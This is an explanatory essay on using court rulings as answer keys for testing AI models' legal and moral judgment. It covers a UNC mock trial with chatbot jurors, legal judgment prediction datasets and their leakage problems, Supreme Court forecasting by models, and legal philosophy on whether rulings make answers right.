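# Court rulings as an answer key for the legal and moral judgment of AI models

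## What does it mean to use court rulings as an answer key?

Researchers who want to know how well a language model handles legal or moral questions often give it the facts of a decided court case, ask for a verdict, and compare that verdict with the court's. The recorded answer to each test item is its label, and the labels together form the answer key. Computer scientists use the term "legal judgment prediction" for the task of predicting a case's outcome from a description of the case. The survey *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* (2023) describes it as the main predictive task in AI and law. Developers now also use these outcomes as rewards when they train models.

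A mismatch with a court ruling is much weaker evidence that an answer is wrong than a mismatch with the key to an arithmetic test, as a mock trial from 2025 illustrates.

### The North Carolina mock trial

On October 24, 2025, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill's law school tried a fictional robbery case before a jury of three chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The fullest account, UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025), does not give the model versions. The defendant, "Henry Justus", was a Black 17-year-old at a school where one student in ten was Black. The victim, a white 15-year-old, testified that another student had demanded his money while Justus stood behind him with a "menacing" stare, and that he would have had a chance to run if Justus had not been there. Justus testified that he never moved toward the victim and knew nothing of any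 robbery. The prosecution argued that Justus's size and position amounted to assistance, even if he said nothing and touched no one.

Law students played the lawyers and witnesses without a script, and a university librarian fed the transcript to the chatbots as the trial went on. ChatGPT's first answer leaned toward conviction, citing the victim's immediate and consistent identification. Claude's answers favored acquittal from the start, and Grok's first answer was "torn". Cade reports in *UNC Law holds mock AI jury* that all three returned a verdict of not guilty after nearly 13 minutes of exchanges. Their common reason was that the evidence did not prove Justus shared the intent to rob.

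Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed and presided over the exercise, then told the audience how the real case had ended. He had been the defense lawyer, working in the school's juvenile justice clinic. The judge "convicted quickly", and the North Carolina Court of Appeals affirmed.

Had this case been a test item, the label would have been "guilty" and the chatbots would have scored zero out of three. That score would not show whether the chatbots or the judge was wrong. Part of the disagreement may come from the evidence, since the chatbots read testimony improvised by students, whereas the judge watched the actual witnesses. Jon Guze of the John Locke Foundation, whom Cade interviewed, objected that reading a live transcript is not the same as watching and listening. Even if the evidence had been identical, a reader would need some knowledge of courts to understand what "guilty"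 means in the answer key.

### What the two courts decided

A trial court hears the witnesses and settles questions of fact, such as whether Justus "came up off the wall" and boxed the victim in, as the prosecutor put it. It also has to apply the law, and sometimes the parties disagree on a question of law, such as whether standing nearby and looking intimidating can ever count as helping a robber. In many trials a jury decides the facts and a judge decides the law. In the real case one judge did both, which is normal for juveniles. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *McKeiver v. Pennsylvania* (1971), which also covered cases from North Carolina, that the Constitution does not require a jury in juvenile delinquency proceedings.

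An appeal is narrower than a second trial. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's public website, a federal appeals court takes no new evidence and hears no witnesses. Normally three judges review the trial record for legal errors, and they generally accept the trial court's findings of fact unless those were "clearly erroneous". As Georgetown Law's *Identifying and Understanding Standards of Review* (2019) explains, this means that when the evidence permits two outcomes, the trial judge's choice stands, even if the appeals judges might have chosen the other.

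North Carolina's state courts have their own rules, but they defer too. In *In re T.H.*, a different juvenile robbery case, Judge McCullough (2012) weighed the evidence "in the light most favorable to the State" and upheld the finding against the boy. So the affirmance in Kennedy's case probably means that a reasonable judge could have convicted on that record. Because it does not mean that three more judges looked at the evidence afresh and found the boy guilty, the trial and the appeal are not two independent votes against the chatbots.

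In federal criminal cases, a defendant may appeal a conviction, but the government may not appeal an acquittal. A test built from appeals against criminal verdicts therefore consists of cases in which a trial court has already found the defendant guilty.

How sure a court must be also depends on the kind of case. In a criminal trial the government must prove guilt "beyond a reasonable doubt", while in most civil disputes, such as those over a debt or an injury, the claimant needs only a preponderance of the evidence. LSU Law Center's *Standard of Proof* defines preponderance as 51 percent, or more likely than not, and uses the O.J. Simpson trials to illustrate the difference. A criminal jury acquitted Simpson of killing Nicole Brown Simpson and Ronald Goldman, and a later civil jury found him liable in a case over the same killings. The two verdicts are consistent because the civil jury applied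 a lower standard of proof.

The chatbots in the mock trial reported confidence of around 0.55 and called themselves undecided. On the panel afterwards, the philosopher Matthew Kotzen pointed out that if 0.55 is anything like a probability of guilt, it means not guilty in a criminal court. In a civil court, the same number would be enough for the claimant to win. The verdict depends on the standard of proof, so a test that gives a model only the facts is incomplete.

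### Outcomes, opinions and precedent

Courts often give written reasons for their decisions, called opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* divides a typical common-law judgment into the facts, the legal issue, the court's reasoning and ruling on that issue, and the outcome, meaning which side won. A label usually keeps only the outcome, which a model can match with poor reasons or miss with good ones. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which used cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the rated quality of a model's reasoning had almost no relation to whether its prediction matched the court's decision.

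Opinions matter beyond the parties because they can set precedent. In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, a higher court's decision on a disputed point of law binds the courts below it. Even a decision that was wrong under the law at the time binds them until a court with the power to overrule it does so. Most cases set no precedent, because the parties agree about the law and dispute only the facts.

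According to Vogenauer's *Precedent, Rule of* (2012), courts in continental civil-law systems, such as those of France and Germany, usually follow earlier rulings. Most legal writers there nevertheless deny that these rulings are binding, except where a statute makes them so, as with decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Eisenberg's *Legal Reasoning* cites the strictest form of the French position, that precedents never bind a court, and contrasts it with American private law, which the courts themselves make. An American appeals ruling can therefore help create the law that its label is supposed to reflect, while a French ruling officially only applies existing law.

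### How a test turns rulings into a score

The label can be a single digit. The prompts in *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025), a project on Indian court cases, give a model the facts and tell it to answer 1 if the court is likely to rule for the party bringing the appeal or petition, and 0 if against. Other tests, on criminal cases, may require a model to name the charges, the relevant articles of law or the length of the sentence.

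The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items on which the model's answer equals the label. Accuracy alone can be uninformative when most items have the same label. More than 90 percent of federal criminal defendants in the United States plead guilty, according to U.S. Courts' *Criminal Cases*. Imagine a test of 100 defendants, 90 labeled "guilty" and 10 labeled "not guilty". A program that always answers "guilty" without reading the files scores 90 percent. This score, obtained by always giving the most common label, is the majority baseline. A model that reads the files and gets 80 of the 90 guilty cases and 8 of the 10 others right looks worse than that program, because its accuracy is 88 percent.

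F1 is a score designed to catch this. For any one answer, say "not guilty", it combines precision (of the cases the model called not guilty, the share with that label) and recall (of the cases with that label, the share the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The program finds none of the ten not-guilty cases, so its F1 for "not guilty" is 0. The model called 18 cases not guilty and was right about 8, which gives a precision of 0.44, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.57. The average F1 over both answers is 0.47 for the program and 0.75 for the model, so the model now ranks higher.

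A model that beats the majority baseline may still rely on other shortcuts. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) recommends reporting how outcomes are distributed in the collection and comparing any model with crude predictors, such as one that looks only at the length of the text. It also recommends finer labels that separate cases the court declared inadmissible from those it dismissed on the merits, that is, on the substance of the dispute rather than on procedural questions such as deadlines or jurisdiction. A win-or-lose label treats both the same, even though the court may never have considered the substance of an inadmissible case.

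### Why test builders want rulings

Court rulings are used partly for practical reasons. U.S. federal appeals courts alone handle more than 50,000 cases a year and post their written opinions online. Supreme Court opinions are in the public domain, as *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) notes about the ones it uses for testing. Appeals also suit a system that reads text, because more than 80 percent of federal appeals are decided on written briefs alone. A model with the full briefs and record would be in nearly the same position as the judges, which is far from true of a trial.

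A common alternative in moral tests is to ask people to judge short scenarios and use the majority view as the label, but this has its own problems. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), agreement among the human annotators on final labels was 0.881, and most models closely matched the majority but based their answers on different moral grounds. Annotators also have no stake in the answer. In a court case, the parties can lose money or liberty, lawyers usually argue each side, and the judge cannot refuse to rule just because the question is hard.

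Courts also have authority that a panel of paid annotators lacks. This authority is central to Nay's (2022) argument in *Law Informs Code* for teaching AI systems human values through law. Nay argues that surveys, annotators and developers' beliefs all lack an authoritative way to combine many people's preferences, whereas law offers "verifiable resolutions", ultimately from a court opinion. Nay concedes that law also reflects historically contingent political power. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) also bases its case on the public legitimacy of legal institutions, but it treats compliance with law as a "lower bound" for AI behavior and no substitute for the rest of ethics.

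These arguments are about law as a whole, and it is unclear how much of that legitimacy carries over to a single label. One judge's quick finding about a teenager in a school hallway has a much weaker claim to speak for a society than a statute that an elected legislature debated and passed, even though both are law in the ordinary sense.

### What the label may be taken to measure

When a model's answer matches a court ruling, the match can be read as a correct answer to at least three questions: what the court did, what the law required, and what was morally right. Tests do not always distinguish these questions, and the wording of the prompt can change which one the model is answering. *TathyaNyaya* uses a prompt about whether the court "is likely to rule" for a party, which calls for a prediction. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt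 that calls for legal analysis of how an American, English or Irish court "should decide". A model could reasonably predict that a court will rule for a party and also conclude that it should not.

If the label measures **what the court did**, it is very reliable. Barring a clerical error, the judge convicted, and the chatbots' verdict does not match. But nobody had asked the chatbots to predict the judge's decision. If someone had, a good predictor could have used information that no juror should use, such as how often juvenile judges convict. Kennedy's own forecast for such a case, "you will get a guilty verdict a number of times", was about frequency and allowed for acquittals.

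**What the law required** is harder to infer from the label, because the ruling is only evidence of it. The legal question in this case is whether the testimony proved shared intent beyond a reasonable doubt. JD Journal's *Law School's "AI Jury" Experiment Highlights Technology's Promise and Pitfalls* quotes Kennedy, who had been defense counsel, as saying the models "got the law exactly right". The article is also unreliable on details, and wrongly says that a jury convicted the boy. Eli Lynn, a law student, was more critical in the North Carolina Journal of Law and Technology's *From Brainstorming to Juror?* (2025). Lynn wrote that the chatbots seemed to focus too narrowly on whether mere presence makes someone an accomplice, and ignored whether the defendant knew the others involved, from which a juror might infer a good deal.

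*In re T.H.* roughly shows where the line falls. There too, a co-defendant said the boy was walking behind the victim, but the UNC School of Government's *In the Matter of T.H.* records that the victim also identified the boy as one of the attackers and testified that the boy had patted him down. The published facts about Justus include no evidence this direct, so the acquittal looks defensible. The conviction was presumably defensible too, since the appeals court did not strike it down. If the evidence permitted either verdict, an answer key that lists "guilty" marks a legally acceptable answer as an error.

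**What was morally right** can differ from both. Eisha Jain, a law professor on the same panel, raised jury nullification, which is jurors' power to acquit despite proof of guilt when they think the case does not belong in a criminal court. She doubted that a chatbot would ever ask "Why is this a criminal case?" A person could accept all of the judge's legal reasoning and still think it wrong to convict a 17-year-old for where he stood and how he looked at someone. The label and the chatbots' score would be the same whether or not the conviction was morally right.

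## How are decided cases turned into tests, and how well do models score?

A single case like the mock robbery trial reveals little about a model, so test builders usually work with hundreds or thousands of judgments. Because that is too many to prepare by hand, programs do most of the cutting and labeling. Some of the highest scores in the field depend on how the programs do this.

### Building a test, step by step

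The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg is a popular source of test cases. It hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, such as the ban on torture (Article 3) or the right to a fair trial (Article 6). It publishes its judgments online in a fixed format, with a section on the facts, a section on the law, and a closing part that states whether the Court found a violation.

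The builder first downloads the judgments, which narrows the sample because many courts publish only some of their decisions. A program then uses the standard headings to split each judgment into sections, and the facts section becomes the model's input. The builder should leave out the court's reasoning because it nearly gives away the result. Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers in *Legal Judgment Prediction* (2023) and found that some published systems receive the reasoning anyway.

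Next, the builder codes the outcome as a label. In Strasbourg cases this can be as simple as 1 for a violation and 0 for none. Ordinary civil cases are harder to label as a win or a loss because a claim can succeed in part. *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Chinese landlord who claimed about 142,000 yuan in rent, fees and penalties and was awarded about 36,000. The study's legal experts labeled the claim "partially supported".

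The builder then sets some cases aside for testing and uses the rest to train the model. Choosing the test cases at random is easy but risky. Stiglitz explains in *The Predictable Court* (2026) that U.S. Supreme Court cases from the same year share influences, such as the public mood and relations among the justices, so a model trained on some of them picks up hints about the others. Training on older cases and testing only on newer ones avoids this.

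The last step is to run the model on the test cases and compare its answers with the labels, using accuracy or F1.

### Early datasets and their scores

*Predicting Judicial Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) trained a simple classifier on the words in the judgments from 584 cases. The Court had found a violation in half of them. The classifier matched the Court in 79 percent of cases on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) used neural networks and about 11,500 cases. Its best model reached an F1 of 0.82 at predicting whether the Court had found any violation.

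LexGLUE, a collection of English-language legal tests from 2022, includes 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights with two sets of labels. Set A lists the articles the Court found the state had violated, and set B lists those the applicant alleged it had violated. Models of the time reached an F1 of roughly 0.7 on set A and 0.8 on set B. Only set A records outcomes, so it would be misleading to quote the higher score as "judgment prediction".

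The largest collection, the Chinese dataset CAIL2018, contains more than 2 million criminal cases labeled with the charge, the relevant articles of the criminal code and the prison term. Simple programs predicted the charge correctly more than 90% of the time but did clearly worse on the prison term. That gap makes sense because the facts of a wallet theft, for example, fit only a few charges but many possible prison terms. None of the labels records whether the defendant was guilty, which was the only question in the mock trial.

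*Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer, 2021) collected 85,000 decisions of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court in German, French and Italian and labeled each appeal as approved or dismissed. The court dismisses roughly three quarters of them, so a model that always answers "dismissed" is right about three quarters of the time. The best model's F1 score, averaged over both answers, was about 0.68 to 0.70 in German and French.

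Later papers reported much higher scores than these. Medvedeva and McBride cite a 2017 paper with 99 percent accuracy on French courts and a 2022 paper with 98 percent on the Strasbourg court. Such high scores make the problem look nearly solved.

### The court writes the facts after it decides

The person who writes the facts section already knows who won. If the judge who convicted Justus had written one, it would probably have stated as fact that Justus came up off the wall and boxed the victim in, because that finding supports the conviction. A judge who acquitted him would have written that he stood nearby and said nothing. A model that reads either version has little left to decide. The usual name for this problem is leakage, and "hindsight leakage" describes it well because the information comes from someone looking back on a finished case.

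Medvedeva and McBride list several ways the facts in a judgment come to differ from what people knew beforehand. Each side changes its account in response to the other's, witnesses depart from their earlier statements, and the court decides which version to believe. The court then leaves out facts that do not bear on the legal rules it considers relevant. They quote an earlier paper that calls the result "highly selective summaries of the original case record".

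Medvedeva and McBride found that only 12 of the 171 papers, or 7 percent, used data suitable for predicting a decision. Three more might have, but their data was private. They suggest that much of the field has been using the word "prediction" for something else. To a lawyer, the word means a statement about the future, but in machine learning a program "predicts" a label whenever it assigns one, even if the answer has existed for years.

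When the Strasbourg court takes up certain complaints, it publishes a summary of the facts based on the applicant's submissions, often long before it rules. In a 2021 study, Medvedeva and colleagues compared models trained on these early summaries with models trained on the facts from final judgments. The best model was a version of BERT, a language model from 2018, adapted for long documents. Its F1 was 0.92 on the facts from judgments and 0.64 on the early summaries.

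Leakage in the strict sense explains only part of that drop. An early summary rests mostly on one side's account, and the court may later learn things that properly change the result, so the 0.64 reflects missing evidence as well as missing hints about the outcome. It is still the fairer measure of how well such a model could have predicted a ruling.

The other papers with suitable data reported similarly modest accuracies, between 56 and 79 percent across nine courts. Models reached 67 percent in one study by reading plaintiffs' claims and 61 percent in another by reading complaints. The 79 percent came from a paper by Chen and Eagel on American asylum decisions, whose inputs included the weather and news trends. A forecaster can reasonably use such inputs if they help, but a judge should never base a ruling on them.

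I think most lawyers would say leakage matters less when the goal is to test a model's legal judgment rather than to forecast, since applying law to facts that someone else has settled is a real legal skill that appeals courts use every day. But the test is still easier than it looks. A model can pick up on the court's tone and selection of details without understanding the rule, and it never has to decide whom to believe, which the chatbots in the mock trial had to do.

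### Predicting the facts first

Liu and colleagues respond to this criticism by adding a stage, which they call "legal fact prediction". Their model receives the plaintiff's claims and the list of evidence from both sides, and writes down the facts that a judge would probably find. It then uses those predicted facts and the evidence to predict the ruling on each claim. Their test, LFPBench, covers 657 Chinese civil cases in ten categories, including leases, inheritance and unpaid wages.

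They compared this method with predicting straight from the evidence and with predicting from the facts the court found. The table gives the share of claims that two models from 2024 got right. Always answering "fully supported" would score 38.7 percent.

| Model | Evidence only | With predicted facts | With the court's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 50.7% | 51.5% | 55.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 50.8% | 52.6% | 56.4% |

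Across the four general-purpose models in the study, predicting the facts first recovered an average of 38.5 percent of the accuracy lost by working from evidence, but the share varied widely. Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model, recovered about 3 of its 4.4 lost points, while GPT-4o recovered only 0.8 of 5.1. Predicting the facts first helped GPT-4o where there was less to dispute. It raised accuracy from 50.3 to 54.7 percent when the defendant had submitted no evidence, but lowered it from 50.9 to 49.4 percent when both sides had submitted evidence. Two small models specialized in law scored below the 38.7 percent baseline with all three methods.

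LFPBench also retains some hindsight. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the claims and evidence from the final judgments, and dropped cases whose judgments described the evidence too vaguely. The tested model therefore gets the evidence as the court chose to describe it.

Scores here differ by only about 5 points between evidence and court-found facts, far less than the drop in the Strasbourg study, though the two studies are hard to compare because their courts, labels and measures differ. One possible reason for the smaller gap is that the Strasbourg models trained on thousands of judgments and could learn how the court writes when it is about to find a violation, while GPT-4o and Claude had no such special training.

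The wider field has been slow to change its priorities. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Feng, Li and Ng, 2026), a position paper at a leading language-processing conference, describes most research as still trying to improve scores on standard datasets, with little attention to the field's long-term direction.

### Cases the model has already read

Large language models bring a second kind of leakage because developers train them on huge amounts of internet text, including published judgments and news about those judgments. If a tester describes a suspect who confessed after police failed to tell him about his rights to silence and a lawyer, most models will identify the case as *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) and can report that the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Knowledge of *Miranda* is useful for judging another suspect's case, but a model can answer a question about Miranda's own case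 by repeating the outcome from its training text.

Splitting cases by date keeps the test cases out of the researcher's training data, but the model's developer may already have trained on them. Every Strasbourg case in LexGLUE was online years before today's models existed. Removing names helps a little, but unusual facts can identify a famous case just as well.

*Large-language memorization during the classification of United States Supreme Court Cases* (Ortega, Joshi and Borkowski, 2025) studies memorization by having models sort decisions into 15 broad topics or 279 narrow ones. Prompted models such as DeepSeek scored about 2 points higher than older BERT-based ones. The task tests whether models can identify a case's topic, so the scores don't show how often a model has memorized who won.

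A tester can look for memorization by comparing a model's scores on cases from before and after the end of its training data. A more reliable safeguard is to ask about cases that no court has decided yet. Medvedeva and McBride recommend collecting the material while a case is pending, recording the model's answer, and waiting for the ruling. This is slow, but it rules out both kinds of leakage.

### Forecasting the U.S. Supreme Court

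The U.S. Supreme Court is well suited to this kind of test because it publishes the parties' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument, and usually rules within months. Its year, called a term, starts in October and ends around the start of July, so "October Term 2024" ended in the summer of 2025. In most cases the justices either affirm or reverse the lower court's decision. They choose which cases to hear and tend to choose ones they suspect the lower court got wrong, so reversals are more common. The majority baseline, which always predicts "reverse", is therefore high.

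According to Stiglitz, Ruger and colleagues ran an early contest in October Term 2002 between a model they had built and 83 law professors and appellate lawyers, who forecast cases in their own fields. The model used six inputs, such as the type of party and the subject of the case. Both the model and the experts predicted 67 to 68 percent of the justices' votes correctly, but the model predicted the winner 75 percent of the time and the experts 59 percent.

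*A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) applied a similar idea to almost two centuries of rulings, always training its model on past terms to predict the next one. Digital Trends reports that the model correctly predicted 70.2 percent of 28,000 decisions and 71.9 percent of 240,000 votes. Its inputs came from a database of case features coded by experts, not from the text of briefs or opinions.

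Stiglitz instead used a language model, Llama 3.1 70B. The training data covered about a thousand decisions since 2010, with features drawn from the lower court's ruling, the briefs and the oral argument. Stiglitz left out news commentary and anything that became known after the argument, then tested the model on October Term 2024. He also reran the two older methods on the same term:

| Forecaster, October Term 2024 | Votes right | Cases right |
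|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Ruger and colleagues' method | 68% | 72% |
| Katz and colleagues' method | 68% | 75% |
| The same, using only what was known at argument | 68% | 73% |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| Human crowd | about 80% | 76% |

The older methods predicted winners little or no better than always guessing "reverse". Stiglitz's model beat that baseline by nine points. It was better at identifying reversals than affirmances, and correctly identified only 61 percent of the votes to affirm.

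The human crowd came from FantasySCOTUS, an online prediction game. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025), the crowd predicted 42 of 55 cases correctly, or 76.36 percent. The model's six-point lead therefore amounts to three or four cases. The crowd had scored 83.05 percent the term before, so a lead that small could easily disappear in another year. The crowd had an advantage, since players could read commentary and revise their forecasts until shortly before a ruling. The winning player got 484 of 495 votes right, far more than the crowd or any model.

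Llama 3.1's training data could not have included the rulings, because Meta released the model in July 2024, before the test term began. Stiglitz also used other, unnamed frontier models to extract features from the case files. If any of those models had trained on later text, the features could have reflected some knowledge of the outcomes, though there is no evidence that they did.

Stiglitz also checked the model's calibration, meaning whether votes it rated 70 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time. The stated probabilities were off by about 6 percentage points on average. Another measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, so lower is better:

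Brier score = average of (forecast probability − result)², where the result is 1 for a vote to reverse and 0 for a vote to affirm

The model scored 0.17. Stiglitz compares this with 0.35 for a forecaster who is always certain of reversal. A tougher baseline gives every vote a 65 percent chance of reversal, the rate at which the justices voted to reverse. That baseline would score about 0.23, so the model's probabilities carry information about individual cases, but the improvement is smaller than the first comparison suggests.

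Special training may not be necessary for results like these. Stiglitz cites a 2026 paper by Haim and colleagues, who simply prompted general-purpose models about October Term 2023. The models got 76 to 82 percent of cases right, slightly fewer than the human crowd that year. Those scores are true forecasts only for models whose training data ended before the rulings.

### Why accuracy on votes can mislead

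In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of October Term 2025. Some predictions were surprisingly accurate, but Stillwell and Harrington concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' ability, because much of their accuracy in predicting individual justices' votes reflected the Court's usual ideological alignment rather than analysis of the case.

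The ruling on President Trump's tariffs shows how this can happen. Republican presidents appointed six of the current justices and Democratic presidents appointed three. A forecaster who knew only this might predict that the six would side with Trump and the three against him. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court ruled 6–3 that the emergency-powers law Trump had relied on did not allow him to impose tariffs (Bomboy, 2026, *The Supreme Court in review*). The majority consisted of the three Democratic appointees plus Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett. The forecaster would have predicted six of the nine votes correctly, about as well as the older models in the table, but picked the wrong winner.

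The forecaster would again have scored six out of nine and picked the wrong winner in *Trump v. Illinois*, about the president's use of the National Guard. Isgur points out in *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* that Gorsuch and Kavanaugh swapped sides between the two cases while every other justice stayed on the same side.

Now suppose the forecaster predicts a 6–3 reversal along party lines and the Court reverses unanimously. The forecaster again gets six of nine votes right, and this time it also gets the winner right, but it has badly misjudged how controversial the case was. A forecaster can therefore score 67 percent on votes whether or not it predicts the right winner. Stiglitz's model could likewise do worse than the crowd on votes but better on cases, because only mistakes that change the majority affect the winner.

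Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, counts 495 votes in the term's 56 signed decisions. These are not 495 independent tests, because forecasts for justices who think alike tend to be right or wrong together. Feldman compares signals from oral argument with each justice's estimated ideology and with the rule of always picking the petitioner, the party that asked the Court to take the case. Both are good baselines for language models too, because a model that cannot beat ideology on votes or the petitioner rule on winners has not shown that reading the briefs helped it.

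### Why models expect too many split votes

Stillwell and Harrington also found that the models predicted too many ideologically divided rulings, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds. Isgur had found a similar pattern after giving an unnamed "popular AI model" the briefs from October Term 2024. The model predicted that 21 percent of the cases would be unanimous and 42 percent would be 6–3, but 42 percent were unanimous and 15 percent were 6–3.

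Isgur's explanation is that models repeat what people write about the Court. She cites a study finding that media coverage used words like "liberal" and "Republican" about the Court three times as often in 2023 as in 1980. Journalists also have more to write about a bitter 6–3 ruling than about a unanimous one on a filing deadline. A model that learned about the Court from news coverage might therefore overestimate how often the justices split. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training one model with such coverage and another without it.

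Stillwell and Harrington's finding suggests a more specific weakness in spotting narrow grounds for a ruling. Justices who disagree about a large question can often agree on a small one, for instance that the plaintiff sued too late. A forecaster who expects them to answer the large question will expect a divided vote. To predict the narrow ruling, the forecaster has to notice the procedural issue, which may be hard to find in the briefs.

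Stiglitz's results seem to conflict with those for the four general-purpose models, but the two are not directly comparable. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 90 percent of the cases decided in June, when the Court tends to release its most controversial rulings. Stiglitz thinks these cases divide the justices along familiar lines that the model can follow. That figure measures only whether the model picked the winner, while the criticism of the general-purpose models is partly about their predictions of how many justices would disagree. The studies also cover different terms, and Stiglitz's model had trained on thousands of real votes, from which it should have learned how common unanimity is.

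The Economist's SCOTUSbot, one of the better-known public experiments, predicts rulings using a "digital twin" of each justice built from the justice's votes, speeches and writings. For October Term 2025, Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* (2025) invited the public to compete with AI models on some of the term's most consequential cases. Stillwell and Harrington found models too quick to predict a divided Court in this sort of case, so the weakness matters for SCOTUSbot.

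The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* (2026) reports that the bot forecast an 8–1 loss for Trump in *Trump v. Barbara*, the case on his order to restrict birthright citizenship. He did lose, as CBS News' *Supreme Court upholds birthright citizenship, striking down Trump's order* (2026) reports. But the loss was not hard to predict. Feldman notes that the Washington Post had described the administration's chances as extremely low before the argument. The Economist calls the bot's two earlier versions "reasonably accurate" but gives no overall score.

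*Chatrie v. United States*, a harder test, concerned whether police had carried out a "search" under the Fourth Amendment when they obtained a man's phone-location records from around a crime scene. After the argument, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to allow the practice. Before the ruling, National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) described an experiment that gave three commercial legal tools, CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé, the same case materials and asked each to simulate the Court's decision. The Court then ruled 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search. One case can prove very little about the tools, but they produced their answers before the ruling, so they could not have drawn on it.

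Justice Sonia Sotomayor is troubled that AI can predict the Supreme Court's rulings with some accuracy. "It shows we're way too predictable," she told an audience at the University of Alabama, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings*. Some of that predictability comes from the Court's habit of taking cases in order to reverse them. A forecaster who knows no law can therefore pick nearly three quarters of the winners by always predicting reversal.

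Newer models may well do better than the 2024 and 2025 models in these studies. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind. It also warns that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to less traditional questions. Supreme Court rulings are unusual because the justices can give an answer that neither side asked for. The rulings of October Term 2026, most of which are still to come, will allow a cleaner test if researchers record the models' forecasts before the Court rules.

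## Does a court's ruling make an answer right, or only final?

A forecast of a Supreme Court ruling is correct if the Court rules that way. It is less clear what makes a model's answer correct when the model has to decide the case itself. The three chatbots in the North Carolina mock trial acquitted Henry Justus, but a judge had convicted the real boy. The conviction settled what would happen to the boy, but legal philosophers have argued for more than a century about what a ruling can establish, and so about whether this one shows that the chatbots were wrong.

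### Law as a prediction

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge and later a Supreme Court justice, came close to treating the ruling as the answer. He advised anyone studying law to look at it as a "bad man" would. The bad man cares nothing for ethics but wants to stay out of jail, so he needs to know what the courts are likely to do to him. Holmes defined the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact".

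On this view, a model that expects acquittals where courts convict is wrong about the law, however good its argument. A single ruling is still weak evidence of whether a model is right, because the law consists of predictions about what courts are likely to do. Suppose seven judges in ten would convict Justus. A model that puts the chance of conviction at 70 percent then has the law exactly right, even if his case goes to one of the three judges who would acquit him.

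Holmes also rejected the comparison of judging to arithmetic. He complained that people blame judges for dissenting as if one side were "not doing their sums right". He thought the logical form of an opinion hides a judgment about how much competing policies are worth, which nobody can measure exactly.

The British philosopher H.L.A. Hart objected in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that law cannot be only a prediction of what courts will do, because a judge who asks what the law requires is not trying to predict her own ruling. She needs some other standard, and so does a model that is asked how a court should decide.

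### Hart's scorer

Hart compared a court to the scorer in a game. Players without a scorer apply the scoring rule themselves. Once they appoint a scorer, her count is final, but she is supposed to apply the same rule and can still get it wrong. Hart contrasted this with an imaginary game called "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says, so she cannot make a mistake. Hart thought courts are like the ordinary scorer, so their decisions can be final without being infallible. He accepted that if scorers ignored the rule often enough, the players would end up playing a different game.

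Sometimes, though, it is unclear how a rule applies. Hart's standard example, from his 1958 debate with the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, is a rule banning vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Hart believed rules have a core of clear applications and a penumbra of uncertain ones. Hart called this uncertainty "open texture". In the penumbra a court has to choose, and *Hart on Judicial Discretion* quotes him as saying that courts there "perform a rule-producing function".

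Fuller doubted that words alone could settle even the core cases. He asked about a working military truck that local patriots want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the people who wrote the ban on vehicles were probably not thinking of memorials.

If Hart is right, what it means for a model to disagree with a court depends on the case. Suppose a court lets a man drive his car through the park for fun, and a model says the rule forbids it. The man goes free, but the model is right and the label is wrong. If the dispute is about an electric scooter, there may have been no single correct legal answer before the court ruled. Once a court with the power to set precedent decides that scooters are vehicles, that answer is correct for the next rider. Scoring a model on the first scooter case means marking it against a rule that did not exist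 when the rider entered the park.

### Dworkin's right answers

Ronald Dworkin denied that judges have to make up the law in hard cases. One of his main examples was *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. New York's statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the state's highest court refused to let him inherit, with two judges dissenting. The court relied on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argued that such principles are already part of the law, so judges can still apply existing law when no rule settles the case.

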